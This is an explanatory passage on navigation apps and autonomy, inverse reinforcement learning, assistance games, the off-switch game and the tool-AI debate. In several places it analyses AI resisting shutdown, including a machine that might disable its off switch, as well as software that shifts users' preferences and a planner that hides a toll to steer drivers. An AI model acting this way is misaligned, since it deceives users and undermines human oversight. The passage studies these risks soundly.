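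A menu of preferences is the natural remedy, and Fossa thinks it would help, especially with advertising, where a company could ask for explicit consent, and with data collection, if there were reliable public information about which roads are monitored. But some preferences become apparent only when the traffic makes them relevant, and others depend on the circumstances. A driver who avoids a neighbourhood may be glad to cross it on an emergency trip to the hospital or when she is late for an important meeting. She may generally accept routes based on her shopping habits, but not when she is late for work or went shopping the day before.

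Designers could add such cases to a menu, but it would grow quickly. Suppose the menu has ten switches, and the driver would set each one differently depending on whether she is late, whether it is dark and whether her children are in the car. Those three questions give eight combinations, so she would have to choose 80 settings before her first trip. Even then, the menu would cover only the reasons its designers had thought of. If she can't bear to pass the junction where her brother died, she is unlikely to find a switch for it, whereas if she were driving, she could turn off a street earlier.

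Fossa concludes that engineers probably can't eliminate the trade-offs between supporting and limiting autonomy in automated driving. His argument is convincing for cars whose settings are fixed in advance. It is weaker for a car that takes instructions during the trip, as a taxi driver does, though the passenger would still have to realize in time where the car was taking her. He offers his examples as possibilities and does not measure how often drivers have such reasons. If most people care only about time and money on most trips, the problem arises only rarely.

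He also discusses a fictional driver whom Nickel and colleagues invented in 2010 to examine trust in technology. She leaves route planning to a navigation system whose criteria don't reflect her changing needs. She follows its recommendation onto a road she would not otherwise have taken, which disrupts her plans. This could happen without a malfunction, because the system could have ranked the routes correctly by its own criteria. She could also have refused the directions at any junction, so the fourth premise of the GPS argument held throughout, but like Wiener's factory owner, she didn't know she had a reason to refuse.

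A passenger in an automated car has less of that freedom, since the car selects and follows the route, but she may have more freedom of another kind. In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) distinguish autonomy over driving decisions from the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility. A self-driving car may give a blind person or a teenager much more of the second, and they would not have been making driving decisions anyway. Someone who can already drive would trade some of the first for the second. Fossa notes that the two kinds of autonomy seem to call for incompatible designs, because a person who decides how to drive must share control of the car, while many of the benefits for other people depend on full automation. In a later chapter, *Autonomy-Enhancing Technologies?*, Fossa (2026) calls it a simplification to claim that automating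 driving would by itself make people's mobility more autonomous.

Showing that a driver has an end at stake in the choice of road does not show that she should always get her way. Fossa points out that centrally managed traffic could reduce congestion and energy use, and that detailed control by each user would limit these benefits. For instance, the even split between the bypass and the village road would be impossible to maintain if everyone could insist on the faster one. He adds that central management carries its own risks, including surveillance and cyberattacks.

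### Three conditions of autonomy

Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, provides a more systematic way to assess what the driver gains and loses. He adapts the philosopher Joseph Raz's account, in which autonomy requires the ability to select suitable means to one's ends (*rationality*), an adequate range of options (*optionality*), and freedom from coercion, manipulation and similar interference (*independence*). Danaher treats all three as matters of degree and thinks each tool needs its own assessment.

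He sees little threat to rationality. Digital assistants and similar tools presuppose that their users have complex goals, and they supply information that helps achieve them. Long reliance might weaken a person's skills, but on any given morning a driver with live traffic data can plan better than one without it. This benefit depends on what she wants, though. The data helps if she wants to arrive early, but if she wants a quiet road and follows the app out of habit, she may choose a worse means to that end than she would have with a paper map.

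The app increases optionality by letting the driver comfortably reach more places, but reduces it by leading her to consider fewer roads. Danaher writes that Google Maps sometimes highlights a preferred route in a way that leaves only one "live" option and effectively forces the choice. "Forces" seems too strong a word for highlighting a route, and some narrowing is unavoidable. A driver going ten blocks east and ten blocks north in a city grid has 184,756 routes of the same minimum length, far more than she would want to see.

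Danaher allows for this too, citing experiments on the "paradox of choice", in which too many options make it harder to choose, although studies disagree about the size of the effect. So the number of routes on the screen is a poor measure of optionality. It matters more whether the list includes the routes she has reason to want, and a short list can easily omit the best one for her, as the list of three routes to the dentist did.

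Danaher worries most about independence. The driver chooses to use the app, but the company that made it continues to monitor and update it, and may pass her data to others. Danaher takes up Karen Yeung's idea of *hypernudging*, in which software tailors its nudges to each person and keeps adjusting them without her being aware of it. He also describes *micro-domination*, a term from Tom O'Shea's work on disability for the power to impose decisions on someone that are each too minor to contest in court but together have a major effect on her life. Danaher lists "what route to drive", what news to read and which film to watch among the small decisions that people now make with the help of such tools.

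This concern draws on a theory of freedom in which a slave is unfree even if his master never interferes with him, because the master could. By that standard, a company that can change how it ranks everyone's routes has some power over drivers even if all its changes are benign. Google's switch to a fuel-efficient default is a mild example of this power. Still, unlike a slave, a driver can ignore the app or install a rival's, so the power of a single navigation app looks modest.

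Leaving can become expensive, however. Danaher notes that car insurers already offer better deals to people who let software track their driving. If most people accept, insurers may charge the rest more for refusing, and the offer may then work as a threat.

He takes seriously the reply that none of this is new, since people have always manipulated each other and the Catholic Church once shaped the choices of many Europeans from birth to death. But he thinks the scale and speed at which software can interfere may be new, making the interference harder for people to notice and resist. That is plausible for a personalized feed that changes by the minute, but it applies less clearly to a route that the driver can compare with the road signs.

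### Whose interests shape the route

The independence condition also raises the question of what a navigation system's designers want from it. Fossa draws here on a 2018 book by Frischmann and Selinger, who treat navigation systems as "mind-extending" technologies, to which people delegate mental tasks. They grant that these systems have a liberating effect on how people travel. But the designers' intentions, biases, plans and interests remain when a user chooses to switch the system on, and Frischmann and Selinger argue that these challenge her autonomy. A company benefits when drivers arrive on time and use its system again. Its interests diverge from theirs when it also earns money from something else, such as location-based advertising, which Frischmann and Selinger count among the constraints on autonomy.

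Another of their examples is the temptation to speed up to beat the predicted arrival time. The prediction gives the driver a target, even though it looks like plain information about means. A person who set out only to reach the dentist may try to get there by 8.51 because the app predicted 8.52. She now has a small goal that she did not have when she left home, and probably nobody meant to give it to her.

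*Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture* raises this difficulty in general form against Sunstein and Thaler. A person's social environment shapes her preferences as well as her choices, so it affects ends as well as means. This weakens their standard of making people better off "as judged by themselves". If using the app has changed what the driver wants from a journey, her satisfaction afterwards is weaker evidence that it served the ends she started with.

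### Whether the choice of road matters enough

The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham think a bad route matters much less than this suggests. Their 2021 book discusses when people have a claim to information about the algorithms that affect them. According to Fossa, they hold that route-planning systems do not affect "significant facets of a person's life". They count an occasional poor route as a small restriction within a large overall expansion of what a person can do.

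For most trips, letting software choose the route surely affects nothing significant. A driver who loses four minutes on the way to the supermarket has no serious complaint against software that helps her get around an unfamiliar city. Fossa questions whether this is always so, given the reasons people can have for preferring one road to another. He also asks whether to judge a particular restriction by itself or together with the overall benefits of using the system.

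The example of the driver who avoids the junction where her brother died supports Fossa's view. The detour takes only two minutes, but her reason for it is a significant part of her life. The size of the detour, which is all the app can measure, is therefore a poor guide to how much the choice matters to her.

Rubel, Castro and Pham assess the overall benefits by comparing a person who has the software with one who has none, and by that comparison the driver is clearly better off. But a company deciding whether to let her block a road is choosing between two versions of the same app. If the option would be easy to add, the fact that either version is better than a paper map doesn't justify leaving it out. Their argument is a good reason to use navigation software, but it doesn't support every default that comes with it.

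### Which details to leave to the software

This suggests asking, when a person delegates a task, which of the details she left out she would have wanted to decide herself if someone had pointed them out. It doesn't mean that the driver should have to approve every turn.

The final condition is necessary because people can't want to decide something they have never heard of, such as how a navigation app weighs their time against their money. Some drivers would want a say in that if they knew about it. Most would not care which of two similar streets the app picks, so it can make that choice without asking.

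Whether the woman wants to make a choice herself is a different question from what she would choose. An assistant might correctly guess that she would pick the concert, but she might still have wanted to choose it herself, perhaps because she enjoys planning a night out or because she would have thought of her friend while deciding. She might also not mind which restaurant the assistant books, even if she would have picked another one.

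A navigation company could get a rough answer by showing some drivers a detail that its app normally settles for them, such as a toll or a narrow road, and counting how many change the route. If many do, the app should stop settling that detail silently. If few do, a default is probably fine for most people, but a few drivers could still have strong reasons to want a different route. They need a quick way to refuse a road mid-trip without explaining why.

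An assistant that asks about every detail saves nobody any work. The woman with a free Friday doesn't want to discuss taxi companies. But if the assistant had asked her one question before booking, whether she wanted to see anyone, she might have remembered her friend.

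## How software infers what a person wants

An assistant cannot ask a person about everything, and some answers, such as the value of her time, are ones she could not give as a number. Her choices also provide evidence of what she wants. For example, a driver who keeps paying $4.40 to save 4 minutes probably values a minute at $1.10 or more. Software can collect many such choices and estimate how much weight each consideration carries, so the company that makes the software does not have to pick a value itself.

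### Recovering weights from choices

The main technique is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns by trial and error to get more reward. The inverse method starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. For routes, it is easier to talk about costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

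Drivers miss turns, get bored and react to things the software has no data on, so a single choice of route A over route B doesn't prove that A was better for them. Most methods therefore assume only that people choose better options more often. A common version gives worse routes a higher cost and makes each route's probability proportional to exp(−cost), so each extra unit of cost divides a route's odds by about 2.7.

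Suppose the driver on her way to the dentist can take route A (30 minutes and $8.00) or route B (34 minutes and $3.60), and she takes B on three trips out of four. Then

odds of B over A = exp(cost of A − cost of B) = exp(4.40 − 4*w*)

The odds are 3, so 4.40 − 4*w* must equal the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. This makes *w* about 83 cents a minute, a figure she never stated and might not recognise.

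The answer also depends on how reliably the software assumes she picks the cheaper route. If each unit of cost had only half as much effect on her choices, the same three trips out of four would imply a *w* of about 55 cents. Watching her choose between other pairs of routes would help separate her preferences from her mistakes. But some ambiguity remains however long the software watches, because many sets of weights make the same behaviour optimal, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues observed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). If every weight is zero, for instance, all routes are equally good, so any choice is optimal.

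### From taxi drivers to Google Maps

Ziebart's group dealt with the ambiguity by choosing the model that matches the drivers' record while adding no preferences beyond it. Their training procedure works roughly like this:

1. Describe each route by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns.
2. Give every feature a provisional cost and calculate how likely each route is.
3. Compare the predicted routes with the ones drivers took. If the model predicts too much motorway, raise the cost of motorways, and if it predicts too little, lower it.
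4. Repeat until the totals match.

Researchers used GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers to test a model that predicts routes. The data covered over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. The map had more than 300,000 stretches of road, and the model described routes by 22 features covering road type, speed, lanes and turns. The researchers trained it on a fifth of the usable trips, then gave it the start and end of each remaining trip. Its predicted route covered at least 90 per cent of the driver's route on 53 per cent of those trips. A model that assumed drivers take the fastest route reached that level on 43 per cent, but it estimated speeds from road type and might have done better with live traffic data.

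*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper from the same group, added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate weight for each stretch of road, and used 80 per cent of the trips for training. The match rose to 61 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the fastest-route model.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google's researchers later did this for the whole world. They used about 110 million anonymized trips for training and 10 million for evaluation, all from a two-week period. Their largest model had 360 million adjustable numbers, including one for every stretch of road. Once the model has given each road a weight, an ordinary search finds the route with the lowest total weight, so learning changes the weights but not the rest of the app's method.

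The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. Worldwide, the fastest route matched on 38.9 per cent of car trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8 per cent, and the learned weights raised it to 49.6 per cent. Google reports this last increase as a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. For mopeds and scooters, which the researchers tested in nine metropolitan areas, the relative gain was 24.1 per cent.

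Half of the car trips still differed somewhere from the predicted route. The app may have caused some of the agreement, because the data came from trips people made with navigation switched on. A driver who simply follows the suggested route leaves the same record as one who would have chosen it anyway.

The researchers acknowledge that some learned rewards will not reflect what users really prefer. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, so the old weights directed drivers to a long, narrow detour. The gate was never closed, and drivers went straight through. The model gave that stretch a higher reward, which fixed the directions but recorded an error in the map as a preference for the road.

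### Weights that fit nobody in particular

Google's model learns separate weights for each region. Weights learned in one region predicted routes less well in others, which suggests that local preferences differ. All drivers in a region share the same weights, and the researchers leave personalization to future work.

Pooling people like this can produce a route that nobody wants. Suppose half the drivers going to the dentist value a minute at 5 cents and half at $1.50. The first group is best off on route C, which takes 40 minutes and costs $3.00, and the second on route A. An app that averaged the two values would use about 78 cents, which describes neither group, and recommend route B to everyone. The loss is modest, at 30 cents a trip for the first group and $1.60 for the second, and B might be a reasonable guess for a stranger.

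The survey in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* suggests that such differences are common. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students who drove regularly which of seven routes between two familiar places they preferred under six conditions, including rush hour, fresh snow and midnight. No route was the favourite of more than eight students in any condition, and only six students chose the same route in all six. At most two students in any condition preferred the route that Google Maps recommended at the time. Nine students disliked exploring unfamiliar areas, eight liked it and four did not care.

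The drivers were a small group of similar people, and Ziebart and colleagues expected a wider population to vary more. Their method can learn weights for one driver from her own trips, but it then has much less data. It would also have to separate her habits in snow from her habits at rush hour.

### Guessing the destination

If software has a model of how people drive to places they have chosen, it can also work backward from part of a trip to infer where the driver is going.

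Suppose the driver leaves work without entering an address. From past trips, the app estimates a probability of 0.8 that she is going home and 0.2 that she is going to the gym. At a junction she turns left, which is the quickest way to the gym but adds 6 minutes to the trip home. Going straight on is the quickest way home but adds 6 minutes to the trip to the gym. If the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(−0.5 × extra minutes), a driver bound for the gym turns left about 95 per cent of the time, and one bound for home about 5 per cent.

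The turn is therefore about 20 times as likely if she is going to the gym. By Bayes' rule, the app multiplies its earlier odds of the gym, 1 to 4, by 20 to get about 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83.

The app could switch its directions to the gym or ask her first. Suppose a wrong switch causes 10 units of wasted time and annoyance, and a question causes 1. The app has a 0.17 chance of being wrong, so switching would cause about 1.7 units on average, and the app should ask. A second turn of the same kind would multiply the odds by 20 again and raise the probability that she is going to the gym to 0.99. Switching would then cause about 0.1 units on average, so the app should switch without asking. With these values, the app should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above one in ten.

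This result depends on the assumed value of 0.5. If drivers often take slow turns for no particular reason and the right value is 0.1, the first turn raises the probability of the gym only to 0.31, and home is still the better guess. The calculation also allows for only two destinations, so if a driver turns left twice to avoid the junction where her brother died, it will show that she is almost certainly going to the gym. Designers can reserve some probability for "neither", but they have to decide how much.

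Ziebart and colleagues tested how well a model could predict where their taxi drivers were going without giving it a complete list of possible destinations. Its best estimate was off by an average of 6.7 kilometres after a tenth of the trip, and still off by 3.3 kilometres after nine-tenths. Taxi drivers go to far more places than most people, so a commuter's destination would be easier to predict. Even so, an error of that size is a good reason for software to ask the driver before changing the directions.

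### Assistance games

In these examples, the software watches first and helps afterwards. A person working with an assistant can also adapt to it by correcting it or making her intentions obvious. The assistance game, the model behind Russell's alternative to giving machines a fixed objective, covers both the assistant's behavior and the person's.

An assistance game has the following parts:

- a set of states *s*, which describe the situation
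- a set of actions *h* for the person and a set of actions *a* for the assistant
- a parameter *θ*, which encodes what the person wants and which only she can observe
- a reward *R*(*s*, *h*, *a*; *θ*), which both players receive
- a rule for how the state changes after each pair of actions
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

*θ* and the first state are set at random at the start. The person knows *θ* when she chooses her actions, while the assistant observes only the history of states and actions. The assistant's task is to maximize the expected total reward, *R*₁ + *γR*₂ + *γ*²*R*₃ and so on.

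Because the reward is shared, the assistant gains nothing by pursuing a goal of its own. It does better by finding out *θ*, so a question can be worth asking just for what the answer reveals about *θ*. If the assistant is helping someone write software, *θ* could be the set of tests the finished program must pass. If it is planning her evening, *θ* could be how much she would enjoy each possible plan.

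### Why an unsure machine defers

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it usually can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that is trying to serve a person would let that person switch it off.

"The Off-Switch Game" describes a game between a machine and a person in which the machine moves first. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The person knows how much the plan is worth to her, but the machine does not. Switching off is worth zero.

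Suppose an assistant could cancel a woman's dinner reservation and buy her a concert ticket. It assigns probability 0.7 to her being glad, which is worth +10, and 0.3 to her being upset, which is worth −20. The three choices then have these expected values:

- **acting at once:** 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- **switching off:** 0
- **deferring to her:** 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring to the person is best by a wide margin, because she can veto the plan if it is bad and let it proceed if it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. The machine needs no separate instruction to obey, because it can learn about the objective it is trying to serve from her decision.

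If the woman makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, the value of deferring falls to 7 − 13*e*. At an error rate of 10 per cent, deferring is worth 5.7, still far more than acting. It is worse than acting only if she is wrong more than 46 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

The margin is much smaller if the machine is confident. Suppose it assigns probability 0.95 to the good outcome and 0.05 to the bad one. Acting is then worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. At an error rate of 10 per cent, deferring is worth 8.45, so the machine does slightly better by acting without her approval. She loses her veto because the machine is surer of what she wants, even though her judgment is no worse than before.

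Hadfield-Menell's group derive a formula for this trade-off when the machine's belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The gain from deferring is

*σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × *C*

where *S* measures how much more likely the person is to allow a plan as its value to her rises, and *C* is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. Uncertainty and good human judgment both favour deferring, while a strong opinion on the machine's part counts against it. If the machine is completely certain, deferring is optimal only when the person never makes a mistake.

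Sometimes a machine should act without letting a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. But the same reasoning would lead a machine to deny an adult the switch whenever it overestimated its knowledge of her. Designers cannot solve this just by making machines very unsure, because the paper finds that too much uncertainty makes a machine less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. The paper also assumes that the machine can learn about the objective only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

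*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, on the grounds that the patterns assumed in the original are usually unrealistic. How people make mistakes therefore matters a good deal, and an experiment with the computer game Minecraft provides some evidence about this.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only in toy settings with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a person and an assistant build a house together from Minecraft blocks on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions. Only the person can see the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal by either of them earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

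An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own blocks improved the results a little, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant that gets no reward for the person's work may have an incentive to prevent that work.

Their own method separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One part of a neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position, and another predicts the person's next move. The program then uses these estimates to search and score possible sequences of moves, much as a chess program does.

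The researchers first tested the assistant with a simulated person. Working alone, the simulated person placed or removed 245 blocks. With the new assistant, that number fell to 179, and the assistant built 26 per cent of the house. An assistant trained to imitate recordings of a human helper, a method similar to an early stage in training chatbots, reduced the number only to 241.

Then 16 people each built a house four times, once alone and once each with the imitation-trained assistant, the new assistant and an expert human helper, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, the new one 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how the new assistant handled corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one extra block, it broke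 the others.

To train such an assistant, the researchers needed a model of how people play. They compared eight, two of which assumed that people choose nearly the best action, with one allowing for random errors in the usual way. Both predicted real players' moves poorly. After five minutes, the simulated players had finished 96 or 97 per cent of a house, whereas real players had finished 42 per cent. Assistants trained with these two models also performed worst. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of recorded players. The assumption that people choose better options more often is the same one used to infer a trip to the gym from a left turn. It may work well for a single junction, but Laidlaw and colleagues show that it can be far off when a person has to plan a long series of moves.

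The experiment is good evidence that software can infer a complicated goal from a person's behaviour, and can help before it has inferred the whole goal. But the goal was unusually well suited to the method, because the researchers chose each house and the player had a complete blueprint that never changed. Someone designing her own house would have to decide what she wanted as she went along, so at some stages she would have no blueprint for the assistant to infer.

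### Helping without inferring a goal

An assistant might avoid this difficulty by not guessing. If someone is carrying a heavy box towards two doors and a trolley is blocking one, the assistant can move the trolley so that she can use either door, without knowing which room she is going to.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) builds on this idea using *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's present action affects what happens later. Formally, it is the mutual information between her action and the future state, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. With the trolley in the way, she ends up in the same room whatever she does, so her empowerment is zero. If the trolley is moved and she is equally likely to choose either door, her choice determines which of two outcomes occurs, so her empowerment is one bit.

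To estimate this in larger settings, the researchers train two predictors of the future, one that uses the person's action and one that doesn't. The more her action improves the prediction, the higher the assistant's reward.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a person's average reward (how well she gets what she wants) cannot fall below a level that rises with her empowerment. One assumption is that her possible goals are spread evenly over every state she could reach. That seems far from ordinary life, where a driver goes to the same dozen places again and again and would gain little from easier access to every car park in the county.

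The main test used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare meals in an awkward kitchen. A program that imitated human players took the person's role. In the three kitchens tested, the empowerment method scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3, a method that tried to infer the reward scored 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2, and an assistant that moved at random scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3. The inference method did no better than random moves in one kitchen and much worse in another, so beating it is weak evidence against inferring goals in general. The researchers did not test their method with real people.

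Proponents of assistants that keep a person's options open acknowledge the main risk, which is that such an assistant may obstruct goals that narrow those options. A couple who have a child can take fewer kinds of holiday, but an assistant should not hinder them for that reason. A woman who buys a concert ticket for Friday gets what she wanted but gives up the other things she could have done that evening, so an assistant that only kept her options open would never buy the ticket.

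*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the approach to coding assistants based on large language models. Such an assistant's suggestions often begin helpfully but go on to implement something the programmer did not want. The researchers train the assistant to put the programmer in a position to do more, without using human feedback or guessing the intended program. This seems a more natural use of empowerment than the holiday or the concert, because a programmer who receives a short, useful start can still take the work in any direction she likes.

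### What behaviour leaves out

Methods that infer goals assume that a person already has an objective and that her behaviour partly reveals it. But behaviour sometimes reflects other things, such as a lack of information. A driver who takes the $8.00 route every day because she has never heard of route B appears to value her time at more than $1.10 a minute. If the app uses that value, it will keep recommending the expensive route, and she will keep taking it.

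A person may also act on a desire she would rather not have. Suppose she stops for fast food on the way home every evening and always wishes she hadn't. Her behavior leaves a clear record of the desire she acted on, but on Frankfurt's account, acting on a desire is not enough to make it her own. An assistant that learned from this record would choose a route home that takes her by the restaurant.

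Inferring goals is also difficult because people revise them when their reasons change. Suppose the driver goes to the gym on Tuesdays because her doctor recommended exercise for a bad knee. If the doctor tells her to rest it, she will stop going at once, but the app will still predict the gym from her past trips. It will need several Tuesdays to adjust, although she could have explained the change in a sentence. The app also cannot tell from her missed trips whether she has given up exercise, started swimming or postponed the gym until the knee heals, and each would call for different help next month.

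A defender of assistance games can answer that *θ* may encode anything, including rules such as "go to the gym unless the doctor advises against it". The assistant can also ask a person for her reason and learn from her answer, as it does from her other actions. This is a fair reply, and it supports building assistants that people can talk to over those that only watch. But a richer *θ* is harder to infer, because more versions of it fit the same behaviour. It also has to include what the person wants from the beginning. The woman who asked for a pleasant evening out and then realised that she wanted to see an old friend may have uncovered a wish she already had, but she may equally have formed it while she was thinking, in which case there was no parameter for the assistant to discover.

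### Preferences that software can change

If an assistant is scored on how well it satisfies a person's preferences and can also influence them, it can score well by shifting them towards something easier to satisfy, as well as by satisfying them as they are.

Suppose a navigation app learns from a driver's satisfaction with each trip, rated from 0 to 10. She prefers the coast road, but it is often jammed, so she rates those trips 6 on average. If the app sent her down the motorway instead, she would rate the first 20 trips 3, then get used to it and rate later trips 9. Over 100 trips, the coast road would earn 600 points and the motorway 20 × 3 + 80 × 9 = 780. An app that maximizes total satisfaction would therefore choose the motorway, even if nobody at the company intended to change her taste. By her original preferences, though, the motorway would earn only 300 points.

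The ordinary assistance game cannot represent this, because *θ* stays fixed throughout. Software built on that assumption would treat her later ratings as evidence that she had always liked motorways. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) instead lets the person's reward function change, partly in response to what the AI system does. The paper argues that existing training methods can then systematically reward questionable influence. This is an obvious concern with recommendation systems, because what people see partly shapes their tastes.

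It is hard to say what the software should aim for instead. If it serves only the driver's original preferences, it will keep choosing the coast road even after she has come to prefer the motorway for good reasons. If it serves whatever she ends up wanting, it has a reason to influence her preferences. And if it must avoid affecting her preferences, it can hardly show her a new road. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment and concludes that each one either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

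An off switch gives the driver limited protection. In the off-switch game, a person's veto is valuable because it reflects what the plan is worth to them, which the machine cannot change. The driver could switch the app off during the first 20 trips, when she still dislikes the motorway. After that she would no longer want to, even if she would have objected a month earlier.

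## Showing a plan and carrying it out: the argument over tool AI

An off switch helps a person control software that acts. A more cautious designer could build software that only shows the person a plan, which she can follow or ignore. A navigation app works this way, and in 2012 it became the standard example in a dispute about how to build AI far more capable than people.

### Karnofsky's proposal

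Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). The institute used this term for a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It expected an AGI to reshape the world to score as high as possible on some measure, and it wanted to find a measure that would be good for people.

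Karnofsky thought this would be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the measure, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He also objected that the institute had neglected a safer option.

His proposal rests on a comparison of two programs. Both begin by calculating which action, A, would maximize some parameter, P, given a fixed set of data. They differ in the next step:

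- The tool summarizes the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions scored well.
- The agent carries out A.

Google Maps is his example of a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and he can then change the settings, choose another route or ignore the suggestion. He argued that it has "no reason to try to 'trick' me", because it isn't trying to maximize anything by getting him to drive a particular way. Even Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could work as a tool if it listed its candidate answers with their scores instead of speaking one aloud.

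Karnofsky believed programmers could make the same substitution in almost any modern software, as long as choosing an action and carrying it out were separate steps. He therefore thought a tool should be the default picture of AGI. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but it would have no drive of its own and no motive to deceive. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting some and explain why. People could also use it to test an objective before giving that objective to an agent.

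### The exchange with Tallinn

The comparison with Google Maps dates from the year before, in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), which contains an edited call and the emails that followed it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, took the institute's concerns seriously and saw a double-digit percentage chance that an AGI disaster would kill everyone.

On the phone, Karnofsky suggested that a computer able to predict the results of different actions could report them instead of acting. Tallinn replied that the calculation itself would have to be safe, since a powerful system might seize a lot of hardware to produce its answer. Karnofsky later emailed him a sketch of a two-line program that would predict the result of a hypothetical action and print the prediction. Tallinn still thought the arrangement was unstable, because somebody could attach a "trivial 'master'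 program" that repeatedly queried the system for the best next action and then took it. He imagined one that queried it for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless they connect the car to it, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". But he agreed that a powerful tool would still be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about someone attaching it to a runaway program. So even at the start, he did not claim that displaying a plan made its objective good.

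### Yudkowsky's reply

According to LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place, Karnofsky coined the term "tool AI", and Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that tools raise similar difficulties of specification and safety. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, first argued that a planner that gives advice needs most of the same parts as one that acts, including a model of the world and some way to represent what the user wants. He said he would have hired much the same team to build either.

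Yudkowsky also thought Google Maps was a misleading guide to more general planners. Software can reliably find the best route on a road map, but it can't check every possible way to cure a disease, so the plan it produces depends on how it searches as well as on its objective. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Proving that 20 moves are enough to solve any position took people decades and required original mathematics and new programs. A planner that could outdo them would have to be capable of similar research. By the time it was good enough to be useful, it would already be searching for ways to bring about particular outcomes, and the only step missing would be carrying out the plan.

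The third difficulty is that people cannot check a plan they don't understand. The chess computer Deep Blue's full justification for a move would be a tree of billions of positions. A planner might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and biologists might be unable to tell whether the protein would fold as predicted. In the off-switch game, showing a woman the concert plan was better than acting at once because she could judge it. If she understood so little that her decision was no better than a coin toss, showing her the plan would be worth only half as much as acting at once.

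A designer could require the software to produce plans that people understand, but then it has to predict how they will react to what it displays, and misleading them can improve its results. Suppose an app gives route A a score of 10 and route B a score of 6. If the display mentions A's toll, 30 per cent of drivers choose A and the rest choose B, for an average score of 7.2. If it omits the toll, 80 per cent choose A and the average rises to 9.2. Omitting the toll doesn't change the score of either route, but an app that scores displays by what drivers do after seeing them will omit it.

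Readers pointed out this ambiguity in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a thread about this part of his post. One asked whether the tool would predict what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the program outputs it. Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to trick anyone is plausible if the tool predicts the effects of the action, but false if it predicts the effects of its own output. Many recommendation systems predict the effects of their output, because companies train them on how users respond to what the systems show.

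Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that nearly all software works as a tool. An operating system moves data around in memory and a car's stability control brakes individual wheels without asking the user first, but people mostly notice the software that consults them. He added that the institute was not negligent for leaving tool AI undiscussed, since it had not been the obvious solution to earlier researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky.

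None of this shows that a tool is as dangerous as an agent. A comment under Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, grants that a tool may be somewhat safer but denies that the mathematics of a safe tool is much easier. That seems right. A person who can refuse a plan will stop some bad ones, but this helps least when the plan is hard to understand, and those are the plans she most needs the software for.

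### Tools, oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides advanced AI into four types. The travel examples here are added for illustration.

| Type | What it does | Travel example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Processes information without any design for pursuing goals | Software that plots a route on a map |
| Oracle | Answers questions | A system that a driver can ask how to reach the dentist by nine |
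| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | A robotaxi |
| Sovereign | Acts in pursuit of broad, long-term objectives without waiting for commands | A system that manages a city's traffic indefinitely |

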